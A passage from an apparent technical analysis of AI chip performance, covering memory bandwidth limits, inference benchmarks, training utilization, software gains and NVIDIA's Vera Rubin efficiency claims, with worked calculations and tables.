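Rubin is 32 times as fast as the V100 but draws 6 to 7.7 times as much power, depending on which reported wattage is right. Speed per watt has therefore risen only 4.2- to 5.3-fold, and the higher power draw accounts for 52% to 59% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Buyers can get much of the speed added by denser dies only if they can power and cool the chips.

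Progress in FP64 shows roughly how fast chips improve without shorter number formats. Dally and colleagues estimated that FP64 performance rose 20-fold between 2010 and 2020, or 35% a year, and expected AI speeds to slow to that rate once process technology drove the gains. But part of the 35% came from matrix units, which are included in the A100's FP64 rating, rather than from process technology.

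### AMD's chips

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, added matrix units in 2020, a few years after NVIDIA. In 2017, AMD's best data center chip had none, and NVIDIA's V100 was 5.1 times as fast at 16 bits, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. By 2025, AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than NVIDIA's B300.

By these ratios, AMD's best 16-bit speed rose about 100-fold in eight years. NVIDIA's rose 18-fold from the V100 to the B300, but the V100 already had matrix units. Measured from the V100's ordinary cores, NVIDIA's gain is 72-fold. Both companies therefore got a large part of their improvement from adding matrix units, which they could do only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the two companies' top chips have had similar power ratings in most years, so AMD's later gains relied on more power too.

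AMD divides its GPUs into more and smaller dies, so gains per die are hard to compare, but transistor counts and power ratings are available. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* lists the MI355X at 185 billion transistors, 11% fewer than the B300. The MI355X's 16-bit speed per transistor is about 26% higher. But its power rating is 27% higher, so its speed per watt is about 12% lower.

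## When does memory bandwidth set the speed?

Matrix units can only multiply numbers that have reached them from memory. When an H100 generates a chatbot's answer for one user, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as multiplying them, so a chip with twice the peak throughput and the same memory would be almost no faster. For other work on the same chip, memory bandwidth hardly affects speed. Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to predict whether memory bandwidth or peak throughput will limit the speed.

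### Operations per byte

A workload's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline model takes the lower of two speeds:

> attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth sets the speed when intensity is below the break-even intensity, which is peak throughput divided by bandwidth. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line climbs up to that point and then runs flat, because arithmetic now sets the speed.

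| Chip | Break-even in BF16 (operations per byte) | Break-even in FP8 | Break-even in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 37 | 74 | – |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | – |
| B300 | about 290 | about 580 | about 1,730 |

In FP8, the H100 needs eight times as many operations per byte as the H20 to keep its multipliers busy. Whether a workload offers that many depends on the shape of its matrices. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, count the operations and the data for an m-by-d weight matrix that processes L lists of numbers at once. With one byte per value, the result is:

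> intensity = 2mdL ÷ (md + dL + mL)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, processing 500 lists takes a billion operations and moves two million bytes, so the intensity is 500 operations per byte. That is slightly too low for an H100 but far more than enough for an H20. With a single list, the chip still reads all one million weights but uses each only once, so the intensity drops to 2.

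### One user on two chips

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole prompt in parallel, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Decode for a single user multiplies each weight matrix by only one list of numbers at a time.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. For each new token, the chip reads every parameter and does about two operations with each.

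| Per token | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 70 gigabytes | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 140 billion operations | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Tokens per second | 48 | 57 |

The H20 is 19% faster, although its peak throughput is 15% of the H100's. The H100 uses about 0.3% of its FP8 peak. Both speeds assume full rated bandwidth, which real programs don't reach.

### Batches and prompts

Companies that run models serve many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Ignoring everything except the weights, the time per step is:

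> time per step = the larger of (70 GB ÷ bandwidth) and (users × 140 billion ÷ peak throughput)

| Users | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and keeps gaining until 295 users, where it is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

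The H100 is faster at prefill even with one user, because the chip reads the weights once for all the tokens in a prompt. A prompt of 8,000 tokens gives an intensity of roughly 16,000. The H100 processes it in 0.57 seconds and the H20 in 3.8 seconds.

If the model then writes a 1,000-token answer, the whole request takes 21.5 seconds on the H100 and 21.3 on the H20, because the H100's faster prefill almost offsets the H20's faster decode. For one user, the H20 is faster overall only when the prompt has fewer than about 8.4 tokens per answer token.

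### Long contexts

During prefill, the model also stores numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token. This store is called the KV cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, which makes 163,840 numbers per token of context. At 8 bits per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 16.4 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every token it generates.

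Batching doesn't help with these reads, because each user has a different context. In Llama 3 70B, each byte of the cache takes part in 16 operations, well below the break-even point of either chip. When the batching example includes the cache, the H20 decodes faster than the H100 at any batch size once each user has more than about 12,000 tokens of context.

The cache also has to fit in memory. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has 10 left after loading the model. That is enough for 61,000 tokens of context, or seven users with 8,000 tokens each, far fewer than the 295 users its arithmetic could handle. Zhao and Liu point out that the roofline model doesn't account for memory capacity. A chip can fall far short of both its arithmetic and bandwidth limits because it can't hold a large enough batch.

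Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that a server with AMD's MI300X chips generated about 1,970 tokens per second on a model with 405 billion parameters. An H100 server, which had no memory left for batching, generated 643 on the same model.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, make contexts much longer. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens. In *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, Faisal (2026) reports that the median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens in a set of real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for testing.

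The workload has 320 input tokens for each output token, but most of the input repeats earlier steps of the same session. SemiAnalysis notes that the system serves most of each request from the cache instead of recomputing it, so the chip does less arithmetic than it would without the cache. Which chip looks better therefore depends on how well the operator manages the cache.

Prefill and decode need such different hardware that Zhao and Liu recommend running them on separate chips. In the example with 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens, prefill on an H100 and decode on an H20 would take a total of 18.1 seconds, plus the time to send the cache from the H100 to the H20.

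### Getting more work out of each read

Operators can also overlap the two phases on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For a batch of B users, the arithmetic for both phases takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading from memory takes 869 milliseconds for the weights plus 0.5 milliseconds per user for the caches. If the rack does one batch's prefill during another batch's decode, then:

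> time per batch = the larger of 1.5B and (869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. Adding users raises the total output up to that number, but beyond it only slows the service each user gets. The crossing point is uncertain because the article first gives the arithmetic time for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per user and then uses 0.5. With 0.3, the crossing would be at about 1,090 users.

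Epoch AI finds that the crossing falls to 130 users with 25,000 input tokens. The model has to process a long prompt from scratch, and the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the prompt's length. The H20's advantage with long contexts applies when the context is already in the cache and only has to be read.

Speculative decoding raises the arithmetic intensity of decode. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so reading the weights once can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size and speeds up whole requests by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

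Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many groups of weights, called experts. This saves arithmetic, but a large batch still needs nearly all the experts, so the chip does fewer operations for each byte it reads.

### Shorter numbers as smaller data

Shorter number formats speed up decode by shrinking the data, even if the chip can't calculate in them. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, which takes 4.5 bits per value including the scales, shrinks it from 70 gigabytes to 39. The H100 has no 4-bit multipliers, but software can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them on the chip. For one user, the H100 then generates 85 tokens per second instead of 48. The chip's peak rating doesn't include this 1.8x gain.

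On the B300, by contrast, FP4 triples the peak rating over FP8, but one user's decode again speeds up by only 1.8x. The B300's FP4 peak is 50% higher than the B200's, but that does not speed up this decode. With long contexts, shrinking the weights helps even less, because the cache makes up most of the data and often stays in 8 bits, as it does in Epoch AI's example.

The thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 shrinks to about 54-fold for a workload limited by memory bandwidth on both chips. NVIDIA lists the K20X's memory bandwidth as 250 gigabytes per second, so bandwidth rose 13.4-fold. Moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers makes the data four times smaller, and multiplying the two factors gives the 54-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, faster memory accounts for 65% of this gain and shorter numbers for 35%. Matrix units and sparse arithmetic, which supply much of the thousandfold figure,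 contribute nothing to the 54-fold gain. Memory, the largest factor here, doesn't appear in Dally's breakdown or in a breakdown by data-sheet terms.

### Bandwidth per chip and in total

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth each grew about 23% a year across NVIDIA's data center GPUs, while 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew 62% a year. Among each year's top GPUs, bandwidth grew 29.6% a year and the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic throughput to bandwidth grew 30.2% a year.

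At that last rate, the ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth would grow 11-fold in nine years. From the V100 in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, it grew only 1.5-fold, since 16-bit peak throughput rose 32-fold and bandwidth rose 21-fold. The two figures differ because the longer series includes the arrival of 16-bit circuits and matrix units, which raised only arithmetic throughput, and because Rubin has about 2.5 times the bandwidth of the B300.

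The gap is wider in the shortest format each chip supports. Counting only the weights, a V100 needs a batch of 139 users to reach its arithmetic limit in FP16, an H100 needs 295 in FP8, and Rubin needs about 510 in FP4.

Total bandwidth has grown much faster than bandwidth per chip, because companies buy more chips every year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the total for all AI chips shipped since 2022 at about 70 million terabytes per second at the end of 2025, and finds that it grew 4.1x a year. Bandwidth per chip rose by about a third each year from the H100 to the B300, so the rest of the growth, roughly threefold a year, came from the number of chips.

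Total arithmetic capacity grew about 3.3x a year by Epoch AI's count, more slowly than total bandwidth. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the whole period since 2007, but it has kept pace since the H100. From the H100 to the B300, bandwidth and 16-bit peak throughput both rose about 2.3-fold. Between those two chips, NVIDIA sold large numbers of H200s, which improved only the memory.

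The bandwidth total is somewhat uncertain. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to estimate the split from six public clues, such as statements about deliveries. The growth rate ranges from 4.0x to 4.5x depending on which chip versions Epoch AI counts. The total also includes chips that buyers have not yet installed or have already retired.

### Links between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, and even smaller ones run faster when several chips each read a part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results. In the usual way of splitting a layer, they do so twice per layer, which is 160 times per token for a model with 80 layers. The time per token becomes:

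> time per token = reading time ÷ number of chips + exchanges × time per exchange

Suppose each exchange takes 5 microseconds. Eight H100s then need 2.6 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes and 0.8 milliseconds for the exchanges, so they are about 6 times as fast as one chip. With 72 chips, the reading takes 0.3 milliseconds but the exchanges still take 0.8, so they are about 19 times as fast as one chip.

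The amount of data moving between chips also affects speed. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* lists the H100's links at 900 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Those links connect the eight GPUs in a server, and traffic to other servers must use a slower network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts. NVIDIA's racks connect 72 GPUs with the fast links, so far more of this traffic can avoid the slower network.

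Zhao and Liu regard the links between chips as the next bottleneck after memory bandwidth and capacity. They think ordinary transfers between layers rarely fill these links, but that spreading larger models over more chips is quickly bringing the links closer to their limit. Epoch AI's Kimi model leaves the links out. When Epoch AI fitted it to 111 measured runs, effective memory bandwidth was only 30% of the rating, and part of that shortfall is time the chips spent exchanging data.

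### The Inference Performance Index

In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) modeled the limits from arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays together, then searched over batch sizes and ways of splitting a language model to find the fastest setup at each cost per token.

Epoch AI now rates chips in a similar way. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the company's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed workload, measured in GB300s.

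Capacity can increase far more than peak ratings do. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads in the index, with only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit arithmetic rate. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although the two use the same chip design.

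A gain of 25x is surprising because no single chip specification improved nearly that much. Bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and memory size 3.6-fold. A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 shows how these two increases combine. The model's weights occupy 500 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, and a request with 128,000 tokens of context adds about 4.5 gigabytes of cache. The calculation assumes that the context is already in the cache and that only memory limits decode.

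| | Server with 8 H100s | Rack with 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 140 GB | 20,200 GB |
| Requests it can hold at once | 31 | about 4,500 |
| Time per step | 24 ms | 36 ms |
| Tokens per second per chip | 163 | about 1,740 |

The gain per chip is about 11-fold. Faster memory contributes a factor of 2.4, and room for more requests contributes the other factor of 4.5, because the H100 server spends most of each step reading weights for only 31 requests. The calculation somewhat overstates the second factor, since 31 requests would not need every expert. It also leaves out links and prefill, which presumably supply much of the rest of the 25x. Compared with B300s in eight-GPU servers, the same method gives the rack an advantage of about 1.3x instead of 1.9x, so links probably account for most of the remaining difference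 there too.

Epoch AI has also applied the index to chip sales. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only peak arithmetic therefore misses a further gain of about 1.8x, the ratio of the two. On a logarithmic scale, growth in arithmetic capacity accounts for 63% of the 4.6x, so Nexithon Technologies goes too far in concluding that factors such as memory and software now matter as much as the chips' transistors.

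Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from May 2026, was lower. It expected inference capacity to grow 3.4x a year for both short and long contexts, in line with growth in arithmetic speed. The estimate covered only chips in 72-GPU racks, so it left out the gain from replacing eight-GPU servers with racks. That kind of gain occurs once with each change of system design.

### Whose workload?

The result of any such index depends on the workload. For a 70-billion-parameter model with one user and a short context, a GB300 is only 2.4 times as fast as an H100, which is the ratio of their bandwidths. For agents with long contexts, the index gives a 25-fold gain. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200s and GB300s could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold difference.

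The choice of model matters just as much. NVIDIA advertises that a GB300 rack does up to 15 times as much agent work per megawatt as an H200 server with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3, though these are a seller's best cases. Much of the 80x is probably because Kimi K3 doesn't fit on the older server. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes in 4 bits, and eight H200s hold only 1,128. The DeepSeek figure somewhat supports Epoch AI's 25x, because a GB300 draws about twice the power of an H200, so 15x per megawatt is roughly 30x per chip.

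An index built on today's models also exaggerates past progress. When the H100 came out in 2022, few customers wanted to run a trillion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of context, so most never experienced the low speed that the index assigns to it. The 25x figure is appropriate for forecasting how many current agents the world's chips can run, but it overstates how much better chips have become at the work people did at the time.

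The objection also applies to peak throughput, which is the right measure only for work with high arithmetic intensity, such as prefill. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from researchers in Edinburgh and London that maps cost, speed and accuracy for many combinations of chip and task, instead of producing a single ranking. Buyers then have to find the combination closest to their own.

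## How much of the peak do real workloads achieve?

Large training runs usually reach about 35% to 50% of a chip's 16-bit peak. No single percentage is as useful for running finished models, because the chip's output depends heavily on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. In both training and running models, better software can more than double a chip's speed after it goes on sale.

### Model FLOP utilization

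The usual measure for training is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PaLM*, a paper on a Google language model. For a language model, the formula is:

> MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak throughput per chip

The factor of six comes from the three matrix multiplications used in training, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are a small part of the total.

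Chips often do more arithmetic than this. To save memory, developers discard many intermediate results and recompute them when calculating the gradients. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, so the chip does eight operations per parameter instead of six.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts recomputed operations, which model FLOP utilization (MFU) leaves out. PaLM had an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%. HFU measures how busy the circuits are, but a developer can raise it by recomputing more, which doesn't train the model any faster. MFU is therefore the better input for a forecast.

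### Where the rest goes

Even a program that only multiplies large matrices can't reach the full peak. In 2024, SemiAnalysis measured about 720 trillion operations per second on an H100 in BF16, or 73% of the rating. One reason is that the rating assumes the top clock speed, but this work draws so much power that the chip lowers its clock. Meta saw a smaller effect of this kind when it trained Llama 3 405B, with throughput varying by 1% to 2% over the day as the temperature changed.

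Real networks also contain steps, such as normalization, that do little arithmetic for each byte they read. The matrix units are idle during these steps and while a chip waits for results from other chips.

Chips also lose time to pipeline gaps. Developers often divide a network's layers among groups of chips. The last group is idle until the first batch of data reaches it, and the first group later waits for gradients to come back from the others. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists 2.06 seconds of such gaps in a 19.9-second training step, about 10%.

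Failures take up time that a short speed test doesn't measure. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, but still spent more than 90% of the time training. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google states that its own AI chips, called TPUs, were computing 93.4% of the time, and that about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats. New steps therefore took up about 89% of the time. At that rate, an MFU of 40% during normal operation would be about 36% over the whole run.

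### One training run, several percentages

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours, which gives the speed of each chip:

> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.66 million × 3,600 seconds) = 343 trillion operations per second

DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic peak but slower links between chips. It achieved 35% of the chip's BF16 peak, or 17% of its FP8 peak. Neither figure is quite right as a measure of utilization, because DeepSeek used FP8 for only part of the work.

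The result also depends on which operations are counted. The factor of six leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek's own count includes them and comes to 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the BF16 peak. A looser convention also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses, and gives 432 trillion, or 44%. Reported utilization for the same training run can therefore range from 17% to 44%.

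A new number format can lower utilization even as it speeds up training. NVIDIA's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* reports that the company's FP8 software sped up training of BERT, an older language model, by 37% on the same hardware. Because the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, a program that had reached 40% of the BF16 peak would reach 27% of the FP8 peak after the same speedup.

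### Training figures since 2022

Few developers of leading models publish their utilization, and those who do may be the ones with good results. Apple reported an MFU of about 52% for the larger of its 2024 language models. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B, depending on the number of chips and the length of the training texts. In 2025, Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs.

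The best figures for Blackwell come from NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3 as a test model. They were measured in speed tests rather than complete training runs, so they exclude time lost to failures.

| Model | Year | Chip | Trillion operations per second | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
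| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 127 | 46% | – |
| Apple's server model | 2024 | TPU v4 | about 143 | 52% | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | H100 | 380 to 430 | 38% to 43% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | 343 (385 with attention) | 35% (39%) | 17% (19%) |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | probably H100 | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | 2026 | GB200 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | 2026 | GB300 | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |

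The share of the BF16 peak shows no clear trend over these years. It had risen earlier, from the 21% that Chowdhery and colleagues estimated for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Since PaLM, developers have kept the share roughly steady while the chips' BF16 peak rose ninefold, from 275 trillion operations per second on the TPU v4 to 2,500 trillion on the GB300. They did so partly by switching to FP8, a shorter format, in later runs. No run in the table exceeds 25% of the FP8 peak.

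### Faster software on the same chips

Software gains are easiest to see when the chip stays the same. MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons. In its training tests, NVIDIA's A100 became up to 2.5 times as fast between its first results in 2020 and its results in late 2022. NVIDIA also reported that the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in its first results, but up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 in its latest results. On a logarithmic scale, software that also worked on the older chip therefore accounts for about half of the 6.7x gain.

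Inference software has improved faster still. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks reached up to 2.7 times their earlier throughput on MLPerf's DeepSeek R1 test after six months. SemiAnalysis tracks such gains in InferenceX, a public benchmark that it reruns as the software changes. The table combines results from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) and the PyTorch software project.

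| Chip | Model | Period | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2x |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 1.7x |
| GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 5x |
| AMD MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to May 2026 | Over 100x |

The largest gains partly reflect slow starting points and changes in setup. On the day DeepSeek V4 came out, AMD's chip produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, and the later version also switched from FP8 to FP4. The 5x gain on the GB300 compares a setup that predicts several tokens at once with an earlier one that doesn't. The 1.7x gain on the B200 is a cleaner comparison because the response speed and the power per chip stayed fixed.

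Patel and colleagues attribute the H200's flat result to its mature software, which already ran close to the theoretical limit for that workload. New chips have more room to improve. When the GB300 was new, it was up to 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP8, even though the two have the same FP8 rating. In FP4, it was only 1.1 times as fast, despite a rating 1.5 times as high. Patel and colleagues suspect that the software was not yet fully optimized.

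Work with AI agents leaves even more to software. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays its recorded coding sessions. A system that fails to reuse its stored results does the same prefill again and again. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe fixes that developers made with the help of the benchmark:

- One of AMD's programs had reused stored results for only 5.6% of the text. After a fix it reused 96%.
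- Another program had compiled new code for nearly every length of context. Compiling it once raised output by 27%.
- NVIDIA's software had converted the whole conversation into tokens at every turn. Converting only the new part cut the average processing time from 185 to 11 milliseconds.

Developers measured these gains on different models and chips, so they can't be multiplied together. Some also have drawbacks. For example, one scheduling change raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

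Benchmarks that measure only throughput can also rate a system as fast when its outputs are wrong. In one system, stored results ended up in the wrong places after a transfer between chips, and the model answered correctly in only 2 of 128 trials.

### How response speed changes the comparison

Larger batches raise total output but make each user wait longer for the next token. In one setup described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut total output per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

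When chips are set up to generate text as fast as possible for each user, they fall far short of even the limit set by memory bandwidth. By that limit, a server with eight B200s could generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, in 4-bit form. The best results with ordinary software on the same family of models were 181 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 256 with 1,000-token prompts. GPU programs normally run as thousands of small pieces, and the time spent starting and coordinating them matters little with a large batch but more with a small one. TileRT, a program that merges the pieces into one but serves only one user at a time, reached 340 and 494 tokens per second in the same two tests on eight B200s, even though it used 8-bit rather than 4-bit weights.

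One chip's apparent advantage over another also depends on the required speed. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 generation at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116.

A simple model shows why the ratio can grow so large. Suppose each step takes a fixed time, for reading weights and coordinating chips, plus a little more for each user. A higher response speed leaves less time per step, and the fixed part uses up more of it:

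> total tokens per second = (1 − response speed × fixed time) ÷ time per user

Suppose the old system takes a fixed 5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per user. The new system is 2.5 times as fast at both, so it takes 2 milliseconds plus 0.02 milliseconds per user.

| Tokens per second for each user | Old system, total | New system, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 3 |
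| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 160 | 4,000 | 34,000 | 8.5 |
| 190 | 1,000 | 31,000 | 31 |
| 200 | 0 | 30,000 | No limit |

No part of the new system is more than 2.5 times as fast as its counterpart in the old one, yet the new system has a 31-fold advantage at a point just below the old system's top speed. A seller who quotes an "up to" figure can choose that point for the comparison.

### NVIDIA's thirtyfold claim for Vera Rubin

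Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera processors. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that it delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agent workloads. According to NVIDIA's technical article, this comparison used the DeepSeek V4 Pro model and the AgentX recordings, at 160 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not reviewed them when the claim was published.

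The chips' specifications explain only a small part of the 30x. The table divides Rubin's figures by the GB300's and then adjusts for power, using 1,400 watts for the GB300 and both reported wattages for Rubin.

| Specification | Rubin ÷ GB300 | Per watt, Rubin at 1,800 W | Per watt, Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 peak | 2.3x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Dense FP8 peak | 3.5x | 2.7x | 2.1x |
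| Memory bandwidth | 2.5x to 2.8x | 1.9x to 2.1x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Speed of links between GPUs | 2x | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| Memory size | 1x | 0.8x | 0.6x |

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the higher bandwidth ratio, which fits NVIDIA's earlier target of 22 terabytes per second. The lower ratio uses the 19.2 terabytes per second that NVIDIA lists now. Sparsity could at most double arithmetic speed, and memory would still limit much of the work. The hardware alone therefore suggests a gain of roughly 2x per watt when both racks run large batches.

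Tests on another model agree with that estimate. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on an early Vera Rubin rack and reported ten times the tokens per megawatt of a GB200 rack, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 results used software from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin data, which they had not verified, with their own GB300 results from July 2026. Rubin's lead was close to 2x up to 100 tokens per second per user, about 4x at 200, and 5.4x at 300, a speed at which the GB300 could barely run the model.

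At 160 tokens per second, these results imply a lead of about 3x, a tenth of NVIDIA's 30x. CoreWeave used single requests with 8,000 input tokens, while the AgentX sessions have much longer contexts and use a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both differences make each step take longer on the GB300 and bring it closer to its top speed. Software may also matter, since NVIDIA tuned and measured both systems. NVIDIA has not published a breakdown of the 30x. On a logarithmic scale, a 2x hardware gain would account for a fifth of it, and the 3x from the DeepSeek R1 tests for about a third.

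A later benchmark shows how unevenly loaded the two systems can be. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt on MLPerf Endpoints with the Kimi K3 model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, a rate that includes the wait for the first token.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
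| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's lead over the GB300 system is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per GPU. Each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests at once, while the GB300 system had only one request per GPU and so gained almost nothing from batching. The GB300 system also ran somewhat faster than the required 50 tokens per second, and it might have served more users if it had been set up to run closer to that minimum. MLCommons had verified the GB300 results, but Rubin's were still provisional.

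NVIDIA also claims up to 35 times lower cost per token than the GB300. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $2.36 for a GB300, and they find a slightly smaller gain per dollar than per megawatt. NVIDIA's claimed cost gain is larger than its 30x gain per megawatt, so the company must have used different cost assumptions or a different response speed.

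The 30x may be correct for the speed NVIDIA chose, but few users get answers that fast. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the premium "fast modes" of leading models. In February 2026, the typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second. At that speed, Rubin's measured lead on the model was close to 2x.

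## Which of these gains can keep compounding?

Gains from smaller number formats and higher utilization have limits that are already close, because a number needs at least one bit and a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Denser transistors, extra dies, faster memory and higher power have no limit that close, but each takes more money or electricity.

### From 4 bits to 2

Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed, so only two more doublings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. Designers can get more speed than this rule predicts by giving a short format more of the chip, as NVIDIA did with FP4 on the B300, but that leaves less of the chip for other formats. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists no format shorter than 4 bits.

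Developers would gain less than 2x by moving from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers. With the same block scales as NVFP4, a 2-bit value takes up 2.5 bits instead of 4.5, so the data shrink by a factor of 1.8. In training, the layers that stay in BF16 limit the speedup. If those layers account for 15% of the arithmetic, 4-bit circuits rated at four times the BF16 speed make training 2.8x faster, and 2-bit circuits rated at eight times make it 3.9x faster, a further gain of only 1.4x.

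Lost accuracy could cancel even that. The formula that Kumar and colleagues fitted to their training runs gives an optimum of 7 to 8 bits, which implies that its constant γ is about 3.9. With that value, a 4-bit model performs like a full-precision model with 26% as many parameters, and a 2-bit model like one with 6%. A 2-bit model would therefore need about four times as many parameters to match a 4-bit one, and would take twice as long to train even if the chip ran twice as fast. The formula overstates the loss of accuracy at 4 bits, which newer methods have cut to about 1%. Similar methods might help at 2 bits, but they would have fewer values to work with, since a 2-bit format has only four.

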